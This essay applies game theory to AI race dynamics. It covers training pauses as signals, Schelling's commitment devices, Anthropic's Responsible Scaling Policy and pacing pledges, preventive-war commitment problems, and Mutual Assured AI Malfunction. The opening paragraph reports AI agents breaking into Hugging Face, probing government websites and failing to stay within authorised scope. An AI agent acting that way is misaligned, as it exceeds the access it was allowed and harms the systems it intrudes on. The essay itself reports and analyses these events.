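In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The month before, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

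One could read these decisions as signals that the companies would accept a slower race. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that any visible act by a developer can serve as a signal, whether or not the developer intends it to. The companies probably gave something up by making these decisions. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI was holding back while a competitor moved ahead.

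But a company with no interest in restraint might have done the same. Engineers who cannot keep their agents inside a test environment have a practical reason to stop training them. Customers may not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have frightened investors. The company had legal reasons for caution too, since a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had begun and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry.

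Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI would slow down to help bring about mutual restraint, and OpenAI then pauses. If a company willing to do this would have paused with 95% probability, and a purely self-interested one with 80% probability, the pause raises the observer's estimate to only about 54%. What a company gives up by pausing affects the estimate only if it would deter a self-interested company more than a cooperative one.

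OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). This condition supports the safety reading because it concerns fixing a problem and doesn't depend on what competitors do. The pauses are decent evidence that the companies took the incidents seriously, but weak evidence that they would give up a lead. A pause that continued after the repairs, while rivals kept releasing models, would be much stronger evidence that they would.

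Foreign governments may interpret these events in yet another way. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as an extension of American state power, according to research by Xiao quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Officials in Beijing could likewise see a company's pause as American policy. They could also see it as a ploy, since China has already dismissed calls for a slowdown as a delaying tactic, and they have no independent way to confirm that training has stopped.

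Inspection would be harder to fake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. A developer with something to hide should have more to lose from this, provided the evaluators can see the most sensitive projects and are free to report what they find.

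## Binding oneself: threats, promises and conditional pledges

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, provided the other side can see that they are gone. A developer that lets outside evaluators into its most sensitive projects, for example, gives up the option of cheating secretly.

One of his examples is a house that is worth $20,000 to one buyer and no more than $15,000 to anyone else. Any price in between would suit both sides, and the seller has no reason to believe the buyer if he claims that $16,000 is his limit. But if the buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can then only take $16,000 or sell to someone else for less.

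### Threats and promises in a game tree

Suppose government A threatens to stop selling chips to government B if B starts to race. B moves first, and A responds.

- If B holds back, A gets 4 and B gets 2.
- If B races, A chooses what to do next.
  - If A does nothing, A gets 2 and B gets 4.
  - If A stops the sales, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

Solving a game tree starts with the last move. Once B has raced, A gets 2 by doing nothing and 1 by stopping the sales, so it does nothing. B can work this out in advance. It expects 4 from racing and 2 from holding back, so it ignores the threat and races.

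Now suppose A first passes a law that stops the sales automatically if B races. B would get 0 from racing, so it holds back, and A gets 4 instead of 2. A gains by giving up the option to keep selling after B races, even though it would have preferred to use that option if B raced. A could get B to hold back without giving up the option by accepting a penalty of more than 1 for using it.

Promises have the same problem, since A does better in the running example by breaking a promise to hold back. But suppose B chooses first, and A will forfeit a deposit worth 3 if it races after B has held back. Cheating then gets A 2 rather than 5, so A would keep its promise. B therefore holds back, and both get 3.

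When a threat works, the party that made it loses nothing, because it doesn't have to carry the threat out. A promise still has to be kept after it works, so the temptation to break it lasts as long as the agreement does.

### Schelling's devices

The easiest way to bind oneself is to stake one's reputation. A negotiator that takes a public position will find it harder to retreat, because if it does, others will doubt its word in later negotiations and its own supporters may impose the audience costs discussed earlier.

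A contract can impose a more definite penalty, as the bet on the house did. But someone has to enforce the contract, and whoever would collect the penalty must have no reason to waive it. Two governments have no court with power over both of them, which is why proposals for AI agreements often involve deposits in other countries.

A bargainer can also act through an agent, who may have interests of their own or instructions they cannot change. An insurance company's threat to sue over a car accident is more believable than the driver's, because the company has a reputation to protect in future cases. Anthropic has given some decisions to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. In April 2026, it gave the trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports (Anthropic, 2026).

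An irreversible move needs no enforcement. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and its enemy knows this. A law that triggers a ban is a weaker commitment, because the legislature could repeal it.

Finally, the sides can split a promise into small steps, so that neither can gain much by cheating at any one step. Suppose two companies each hold security research, and each would lose 10 by sharing its own and gain 15 by receiving the other's. If they exchange everything at once, each can save 10 by sending nothing. If they exchange it in ten equal parts, a company that sends nothing in the first round saves 1 but loses nine further exchanges worth 0.5 each.

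This breaks down near the end, when there is little left to lose. Myerson shows how a continuing relationship can solve the problem. In his example, two players play a prisoner's dilemma and then a stag hunt, and each is friendly until someone is aggressive. A player who is aggressive in the prisoner's dilemma gains 2 but then loses 3 in the stag hunt, where the hostile outcome is worth 2 instead of the friendly outcome's 5. Friendship is therefore stable in both games.

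### When both sides bind themselves

In an earlier example, both sides preferred a deal to a conflict if the deal gave A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the stake. Suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 0.7, while B binds itself to give A no more than 0.55. Either commitment would have worked alone, but together they rule out every deal.

Deciding whether to make such a commitment is a game of chicken. If neither side commits and they split the range evenly, each gains 0.125 compared with conflict. If only one commits, it gains 0.2 and the other gains 0.05. If both commit, neither gains anything. This game has an equilibrium in which each side commits with a probability of 60%, so the talks fail 36% of the time. If each side demanded more, leaving the other only 0.025, each would commit with a probability of 80% and the talks would fail 64% of the time.

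A side that wants to bind itself should therefore do so early, make sure the other side knows, and leave the other side a deal that is clearly worth taking. Bessent's statement that chip controls were not up for negotiation would become much more dangerous if Beijing publicly vowed to accept no limits on AI until Washington lifted the controls.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The pledge did not depend on what other companies did.

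Anthropic relied mostly on reputation among Schelling's commitment devices. No outsider could collect a penalty, and the company could rewrite the policy itself. It had already dropped a smaller promise by May 2025, when it released a model under its third level of safeguards without first publishing the detailed warning-sign tests for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

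Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause pledge. The company explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

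This is the fear of ending up with S. A believable promise to hold back leads a rival with assurance payoffs to hold back too, and both get 3. A rival with prisoner's dilemma payoffs won't hold back, so the side that made the promise gets 0. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the pledge before keeping it had done the company any harm. The withdrawal probably made other pledges less believable too. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

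An appendix contains some conditional promises, which mostly concern models that could double the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments | To delay until it matches or exceeds their safeguards |
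| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these requires a delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that doesn't commit it to pausing.

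### The pledges of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company with access like an employee's, coordination between companies in democratic countries on safety standards and the pace of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first. The same day, Altman wrote that independent evaluators with such access were a great idea and that "we will do the same", according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but did not commit his company to any of the steps in that reply.

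Starting with evaluators makes sense because they don't slow a company down much and could later check whether companies were keeping a more demanding agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that good practices spread without any agreement, because when recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies become more interested in adopting it. If this is right, a unilateral step changes rivals' payoffs a little.

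Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the proposal came from Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public. An equal slowdown would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, so the company's support for one is weak evidence that it is willing to make a sacrifice.

Both companies have kept part of the pledge. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It pays Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving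 nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* from Reuters.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but thinks they fall short of the access Altman promised. He makes the same complaint about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and says both companies have intellectual property to protect.

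Employees also have to feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic went beyond evaluators and said it would wait 14 days before using any model that advanced the frontier to help build more capable ones. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's argument that this is substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly suggests how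 much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, they would add up to 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. In game-theoretic terms, if a rival keeps racing, stopping is the better choice when holding back alone (S) is worth more than a mutual race (R). This holds in chicken, where a second racer adds a lot of danger. Anthropic's argument for conditional promises assumes the opposite, that a race without the more careful developers would be no safer and perhaps more dangerous.

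### "We will if you will"

A company that promises to hold back only as long as its rival does can start racing when it learns that the rival has cheated. Let λ be the share of the period that passes before this happens. In the running example, the cheat gets 5 during that share and 1 afterwards, while the company it cheated gets 0 and then 1. Averaged over the whole period, the payoffs are:

T = 5λ + (1 − λ) = 1 + 4λ

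S = 1 − λ

Mutual restraint is still worth 3 and a mutual race 1. If λ is below 0.5, T is below 3 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The confidence each side needs in the other is q\* = λ/(2 − 3λ).

| λ | T | S | q\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.4 | none |

If training a model takes six months and evaluators report a breach within three weeks, λ is about 0.12, and each company needs to be only about 7% sure of the other. If the first sign of cheating is the release of the finished model, λ is 1 and the conditional promise achieves nothing. This assumes that a company can still catch up after discovering that its rival has cheated, which may not be true when power is shifting.

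The promise also needs a trigger that outsiders can check. Anthropic's appendix depends on whether competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but a researcher told NPR that it is very hard to predict from test results how a model will behave in other settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Evaluators could more easily check whether a company had kept a new model away from its research for 60 days, though they would still have to decide whether a project was really safety work or was meant to make future models more capable.

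A pledge that depends on every competitor complying is fragile. If there are five competitors, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is 59%. Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If every developer promised to match its competitors' safeguards once those safeguards were strong enough, they could all keep the promise without any of them improving its own.

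### Assurance contracts, mediators and antitrust law

An assurance contract avoids this waiting. Each party signs, but nobody has to do anything until enough others have signed. Crowdfunding often works this way, as backers pay only if a project reaches its target. AI developers could sign a contract with a 60-day waiting rule that takes effect on the day the last of five named companies signs.

When five companies negotiate a conditional pledge to slow down, the number of signatures needed to bring it into force matters a lot. Requiring all five protects each company from being the only one to slow down, but gives each one a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. Requiring only four signatures removes the veto, but lets one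 company race while the others hold back.

Making such an offer can weaken a bargainer's position. In the earlier example of a risky demand, B would accept a smaller share if conflict would do it serious harm, and A would demand more if it knew this. A company that says it is desperate for a slowdown invites its rivals to ask for concessions. But offering an equal slowdown doesn't necessarily reveal much, since both players prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race even in a prisoner's dilemma. The company can weaken its position by revealing how much worse a race would be for it, or which unequal terms it would accept.

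A trusted mediator can help here. Suppose each company privately tells a mediator the waiting period it would most like both to adopt, and the mediator announces the shorter one. If A says 60 days and B says 30, both wait 30 days. A cannot get a longer wait by exaggerating, and B already has the one it wanted, so neither gains by lying. Honest answers are harder to get when the sides are dividing something, such as a stock of chips, because each gains by overstating what it needs. METR might be a candidate to mediate, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements with it, though a company may tell an evaluator less if the evaluator is also negotiating with its rival.

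In the United States, antitrust law also generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or delay products. A good motive may not protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Agreeing to admit evaluators is probably much less risky than agreeing to delay models. Companies can lawfully copy each other's restraint if they do so independently, but a public offer to slow down if a rival does could look like an invitation to collude. Using a mediator doesn't remove the problem, since courts can treat coordination through an intermediary as an agreement between the competitors.

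Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 days would go further, because each company would know that its American rivals had to wait too, without needing an agreement. But the White House accord relies on voluntary steps, and NPR took it as a sign that the government would not regulate for now.

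## When power is shifting: why a promise made today may not hold

Courts could enforce a law that made every American developer wait 60 days, but nobody can make the United States or China keep a promise about what it will do once it has become much stronger. A commitment problem occurs when a deal fails because both sides know that one of them will later have a reason to break it. Fearon argues that commitment problems and hidden information are the two main reasons rational states fight. A commitment problem can arise even when both sides agree on how strong each is and will become.

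### A two-year example

Suppose governments A and B have to divide a stake worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and they value gains in both years equally. B has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10% chance next year, because A will have grown much stronger. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner takes everything from then on.

If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole stake of 1 this year. Next year A will offer B only what B could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to B, which is less than 1.3, so B fights.

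Both would have preferred a deal that gave B 0.7 of the stake each year, because B would get 1.4 instead of 1.3 and A would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But by next year A could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for the agreed 0.3. As Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know it would soon be worthless.

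A smaller shift in power leaves room for peace.

| B's chance of winning next year | What B gets next year | Total from peace | Total from fighting now | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Fight |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Fight |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | Peace |

Peace can also hold when war would cause greater losses. Even if B expects to get nothing next year, it fights now only if its losses from war would be less than 0.4.

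B fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept next year. It is not afraid of an attack then, since A would rather take what it wants without a war. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. Control of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq a lot of bargaining power, even though Iraq was never going to invade the United States.

Fearon also applies the argument to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wanted to promise that it would not use its new strength to push Austria-Hungary out of the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. He thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

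B has a commitment problem too. If it could commit now to fighting next year rather than accepting A's new demands, A would have to moderate them, and B would have less reason to fight now. But next year B will prefer a bad peace to a war it would probably lose.

### Powell's general condition

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) looked for what commitment problems have in common. He starts with the most that a rising side can credibly offer, which is everything there is to divide now plus whatever would be left later after the rising side had taken what it could get by fighting. If the declining side can get more than this by fighting now, it fights.

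In the example, A could get 0.8 by fighting next year, which leaves 0.2 for B. So even if B received everything the two sides would save by avoiding a war next year, peace would be worth 1.2 to it, still less than 1.3. More generally, Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the two sides would together save by not fighting.

Speed therefore matters as well as size. In Fearon's longer version of the model, A and B divide a stake worth 1 every year, for ever. Let p<sub>1</sub> be A's chance of winning a war now, p<sub>2</sub> its chance from next year on, c the cost of war to B, and δ the discount factor. B attacks when

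δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>.

Suppose δ is 0.9, c is 1 and B now has a 70% chance of winning. B attacks if it expects its chance to fall by more than 4.4 percentage points within a year, so it would attack if it expected a fall from 70% to 10% in that time. If the same fall were spread evenly over 14 years, A could compensate B each year for that year's loss, and B would not attack.

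Powell finds the same mechanism in two situations that don't look like preventive war. One is a first-strike advantage, which Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight but would each like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two governments dispute a stake worth 1, whichever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning it, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Each then expects 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no division of the stake can give both that much. A government that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the rival. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone often causes wars, since European states had lived with the same military technology for years before July 1914. It is more likely to make other disputes harder to settle.

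The other situation is bargaining over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. The United States could face a similar problem if it offered China advanced chips in return for restraint, because China could use them to strengthen its position in later talks. In the models that Powell discusses, small concessions are safe if each changes the balance of power only a little, but a concession that changes it abruptly is dangerous. Giving up a mountain pass could do this, and so, perhaps, could supplying the last batch of chips needed to train a much more capable system.

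Powell also treats disputes over indivisible stakes as commitment problems, because the two sides could hold a lottery instead of fighting, and would fight only if the loser would refuse to accept the result.

### One state nears superintelligence

Now suppose A's companies are close to building superintelligence, and B believes it would give A a decisive strategic advantage. B's chance of winning a later conflict would fall almost to zero, possibly within months. A might sincerely promise to respect B's sovereignty and share its new wealth, but once it had that advantage, it could ignore any penalty for breaking its word. B therefore has a reason to attack before A finishes the project.

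In this argument, B would fight because it can't rely on A to share the gains from superintelligence, not because it objects to superintelligence as such. Suppose superintelligence would raise next year's stake from 1 to 10, while a war now would keep it at 1. If B could count on a tenth of the larger stake, peace would be worth up to 2 to B, compared with 1.3 from fighting, and A would still get 9 next year. Without a reliable promise, B has to assume it will get nothing next year, so peace is worth at most 1.

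Hidden information adds to the danger. If A's developers keep their best models to themselves, B might attack because it wrongly believes that A is about to succeed.

An attack on an unfinished AI project would usually be preventive, though many discussions of AI call it pre-emptive. A state launches a preventive attack because it would rather fight now than later, and a pre-emptive attack because it thinks its enemy is about to attack. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes this distinction in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a RAND collection.

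It's less clear what such an attack would achieve. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the two-year example, fighting solves it because the winner takes everything. But if B only destroyed a data centre, A could build another, probably in a safer place, and its researchers would still know what they had learned. B would then face the same choice a year or two later, against a more hostile rival.

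### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If preventive sabotage is likely, the threat of it might deter states from trying to dominate through AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system based on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* summarises it, the United States and China would each limit dangerous AI development at home and threaten to sabotage the other's projects if the other did not do the same. Sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that such projects are relatively easy to sabotage and that MAIM already describes the major powers' position.

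Suppose A gets 3 by holding back, 5 by completing a bid for dominance, and 1 if B sabotages the bid. A holds back only if it thinks B has a better than 50% chance of stopping it. To stop it, B has to notice the bid in time, decide to act, and do enough damage. If B has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step, its overall chance is about 51%, which is barely enough. If its chance at any one step falls to 70%, its overall chance falls to about 45% and A goes ahead.

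Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that rivals would notice in time, because reliably observing another country's progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges. MIRI notes that this kind of deterrence also assumes a stage of AI progress that outsiders can recognise and at which they can still prevent superintelligence. A large training run might be visible, but a better algorithm running on existing chips probably would not be. Spies inside the leading companies could help a lot, and the United States and China both have reason to place them there.

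Even a well-informed government has to decide what would justify an attack. Mueller notes that an explicit red line makes a threat more credible, but the rival then knows how far it can safely go. Leaders also dislike giving up their freedom to decide, and he thinks American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out their threats over the past decade. A vague line might keep a cautious rival well away from it, but it could also lead one government to attack a project that the other considered ordinary research.

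A government could make sabotage less effective by hiding its AI projects, protecting them against missiles and hackers, and spreading them over many sites. MAIM works only if both sides remain vulnerable, yet each has good reasons to become less vulnerable. America's AI industry is already difficult to cripple because it is large and redundant, and Mueller doubts that Washington could easily keep it vulnerable on purpose, since private companies own most of it. But an attacker can choose among chip factories, power lines, software and staff, so protecting most of them may achieve little.

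Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical of MAIM. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to such critics, argues that the tension comes from the attempt to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. It claims that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage, so the practical question is whether governments can make the resulting threats more stable. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that a threat of sabotage would work. Governments might still fail to detect a project, agree on a red line or stop the project in time.

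Threatening retaliation may not prevent sabotage either, because a covert attacker may hope to avoid blame. Mueller adds that a state losing the race may willingly accept an exchange of attacks that damages both sides' AI industries, since its rival has more to lose. In the two-year example, B attacks if the harm to itself from doing so is less than 0.4, and a deniable cyberattack would harm B far less than a war would. The most likely preventive attack is therefore probably a small one, and the worst danger is that it escalates.

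### Fearon on AGI and nuclear weapons

We have assumed so far that B's prospects collapse once A has superintelligence. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon argues that this is unlikely if B has nuclear weapons. He uses "AGI" broadly, for everything from current models to superintelligence, and denies that AGI will let its owner conquer a nuclear-armed state or force that state to give up its vital interests.

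He starts from Schelling's argument that nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, 2% of China's population and 7% of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side could win a war between great powers even if it cared less about the result. War between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, so the side with fewer drones and factories can still win if it cares more.

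AGI would change this only if it allowed a state to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to defend itself almost perfectly against them. Fearon considers both very unlikely.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If the enemy has 100 weapons and an attack on each has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. The defender could lower that chance further by using decoys or choosing locations at random. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might disable its weapons for a while, but the attacker would then have to destroy them or overthrow the government before they worked again. States can also disconnect their command systems from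 other networks more thoroughly than they do now, and use codes printed on paper.

Building a perfect missile defence would be even harder. Attackers could use more missiles, decoys, or weapons that change course unpredictably. If none of these worked, they could deliver bombs by undersea drone or smuggle them into the country. Fearon points out that governments have failed to stop drug smuggling despite great efforts.

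He admits that one can always imagine a capability that defeats these measures, such as AI that brainwashes the officers in charge of the missiles, but he thinks that allowing such scenarios makes a useful discussion of policy impossible. Racing to get such powers first wouldn't make much sense, since nobody could trust their own government with them. He also expects long delays between a brilliant idea for a weapon and a working one, because people still have to build factories, settle disputes over money and train soldiers.

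If Fearon is right, preventive war looks much worse to B. The damage to B from attacking a nuclear-armed A could easily exceed the 0.4 that would deter it in the two-year example. B would also do better next year under peace, because A could not simply dictate terms. If B could still insist on half of next year's stake, peace would be worth 1.5 to it. Powell's model gives a similar result. In a version where war destroys a share d of everything at stake, a patient declining state fights only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If d is 0.2, that is 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of the stake or more, no shift in power is large enough to make the state fight.

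One objection is that, by Fearon's own earlier argument, a declining state fears bad peace terms rather than invasion. He partly answers this by saying that a nuclear state can also resist coercion over whatever it considers vital. It could still lose markets, marginal territory and influence over smaller countries. These losses could add up to a lot, but they seem a poor reason to start a war with a nuclear power.

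His argument is weaker if the change is very fast. States need time to hide missiles and isolate their networks, and the scramble to do so could itself be dangerous. He thinks a deliberate first strike would still be unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. His main concern about AGI is that it could help terrorists acquire biological weapons and help people spread disinformation. Washington and Beijing have a common interest in keeping terrorists from getting that help.

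### What leaders believe

Mueller's chapter leads to a different worry. Even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack because it believed otherwise.

Suppose B's chance of winning next year will really be 50%, but B thinks there is some probability z that AGI will reduce it to 10%. Peace is worth 1.4 − 0.4z to B and fighting now is worth 1.3, so B attacks if z is above 25%. In this example, B's leaders could think that Fearon is probably right and still choose war.

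Mueller therefore advises the United States, while it leads the race, not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He concedes that the government has little influence over expectations, because companies attract investment by making dramatic claims. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that the government may not want to lower expectations either.

He is not especially pessimistic, though, because states have usually managed to deter each other from major war, and leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large. China might also be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and then to steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Its leaders may even doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. If so, Beijing would much rather spy on American laboratories than destroy them.

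### Remedies and their limits

A remedy for a commitment problem has to change what A or B will be able to do later, or how quickly their abilities change. A stronger statement of A's good intentions doesn't solve the problem, because those intentions aren't the cause.

Slowing the shift gives A time to compensate B for each small loss, as in the 14-year example. But the effect depends on what the two sides slow down. A cap on training that held both countries at their present level would keep the balance steady, but if the cap ended suddenly, it could release several years of progress at once. A slower race may also prolong the period in which neither side knows what the other has. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same RAND collection, thinks this prolonged uncertainty is the main danger and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself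 leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps has a point about uncertainty, but her remedy depends on transparency, and rivals in a close race have strong reasons to be secretive.

The two sides could also share access to advanced AI, so that B's position declines less. Sharing doesn't have to make them equal. In the two-year example, B keeps the peace if its later chance of winning is at least 40%. But A could withdraw B's access once it was strong enough, which brings back the original problem. Giving B its own copy of the models would be harder to reverse, but would also make B more able to attack. Fearon notes that a rising state can still gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. European powers once did something similar when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make gains of their own.

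In a joint project, neither side would have to trust the other to share the results afterwards. But whichever country hosted the computers could seize them near the end. Splitting the project between countries, so that neither could finish it alone, would reduce this danger but slow the work. Mueller suggests that even a project that included American allies but not China might reassure China a little, if China expected the allies to restrain the US.

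Hostages, such as the chips held abroad in the earlier discussion of signals, work only if losing them would still hurt A after the shift. Rewards have a similar weakness. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. But a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need anything its rivals could offer.

A third party could also guarantee the promise, as a sheriff would for the gunslingers. The guarantor has to be willing to punish A for breaking it, and strong enough to do so after A has gained its new power. The US government could play this role between two American companies, and the United States or China might be able to play it between smaller states. No country could now reliably guarantee a promise made by the United States or China, and none could enforce a promise against a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

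## Repeated play: agreements that enforce themselves

Without an outside guarantor, an agreement between the United States and China has to be self-enforcing, meaning each side keeps it because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. This is impossible in a prisoner's dilemma played once. But governments and companies deal with each other repeatedly, and one that races this year may suffer for it next year.

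### Why Binmore turns to reciprocity

In *Game Theory*, a short introduction to the field, Binmore (2007) denies that mutual racing is paradoxical. Payoffs record what a player would choose, so giving A 5 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint means that A would race if it knew B was holding back. A government that would hold back in that situation has different payoffs, perhaps those of an assurance game.

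He thinks that attempts to justify cooperation in the one-shot game usually analyse some other game. One argument is that two rational governments facing the same problem will make the same choice, so each should choose what would be best if both chose it. But the players in a prisoner's dilemma choose independently, and B won't hold back just because A does. Another argument is that both governments would hold back if each could visibly commit itself to do so against anyone who had made the same commitment. They would, but only because the game would then include a commitment device. This is a good reason to build such devices, but it doesn't justify expecting restraint without them.

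In experiments, inexperienced players cooperate a little more than half the time. After ten trials or so, only about 10% of them still do.

Binmore (2004) thinks that lasting cooperation depends mostly on reciprocity. In *Reciprocity and the Social Contract*, he argues that trust, responsibility and authority can all emerge from equilibria in repeated games. For example, diamond traders in Antwerp hand each other very valuable stones without asking for a receipt, because a trader who kept one would lose all future business. On this view, Washington and Beijing can cooperate before they trust each other if each has a reason to keep to the arrangement, and trust may follow.

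### How patient the players have to be

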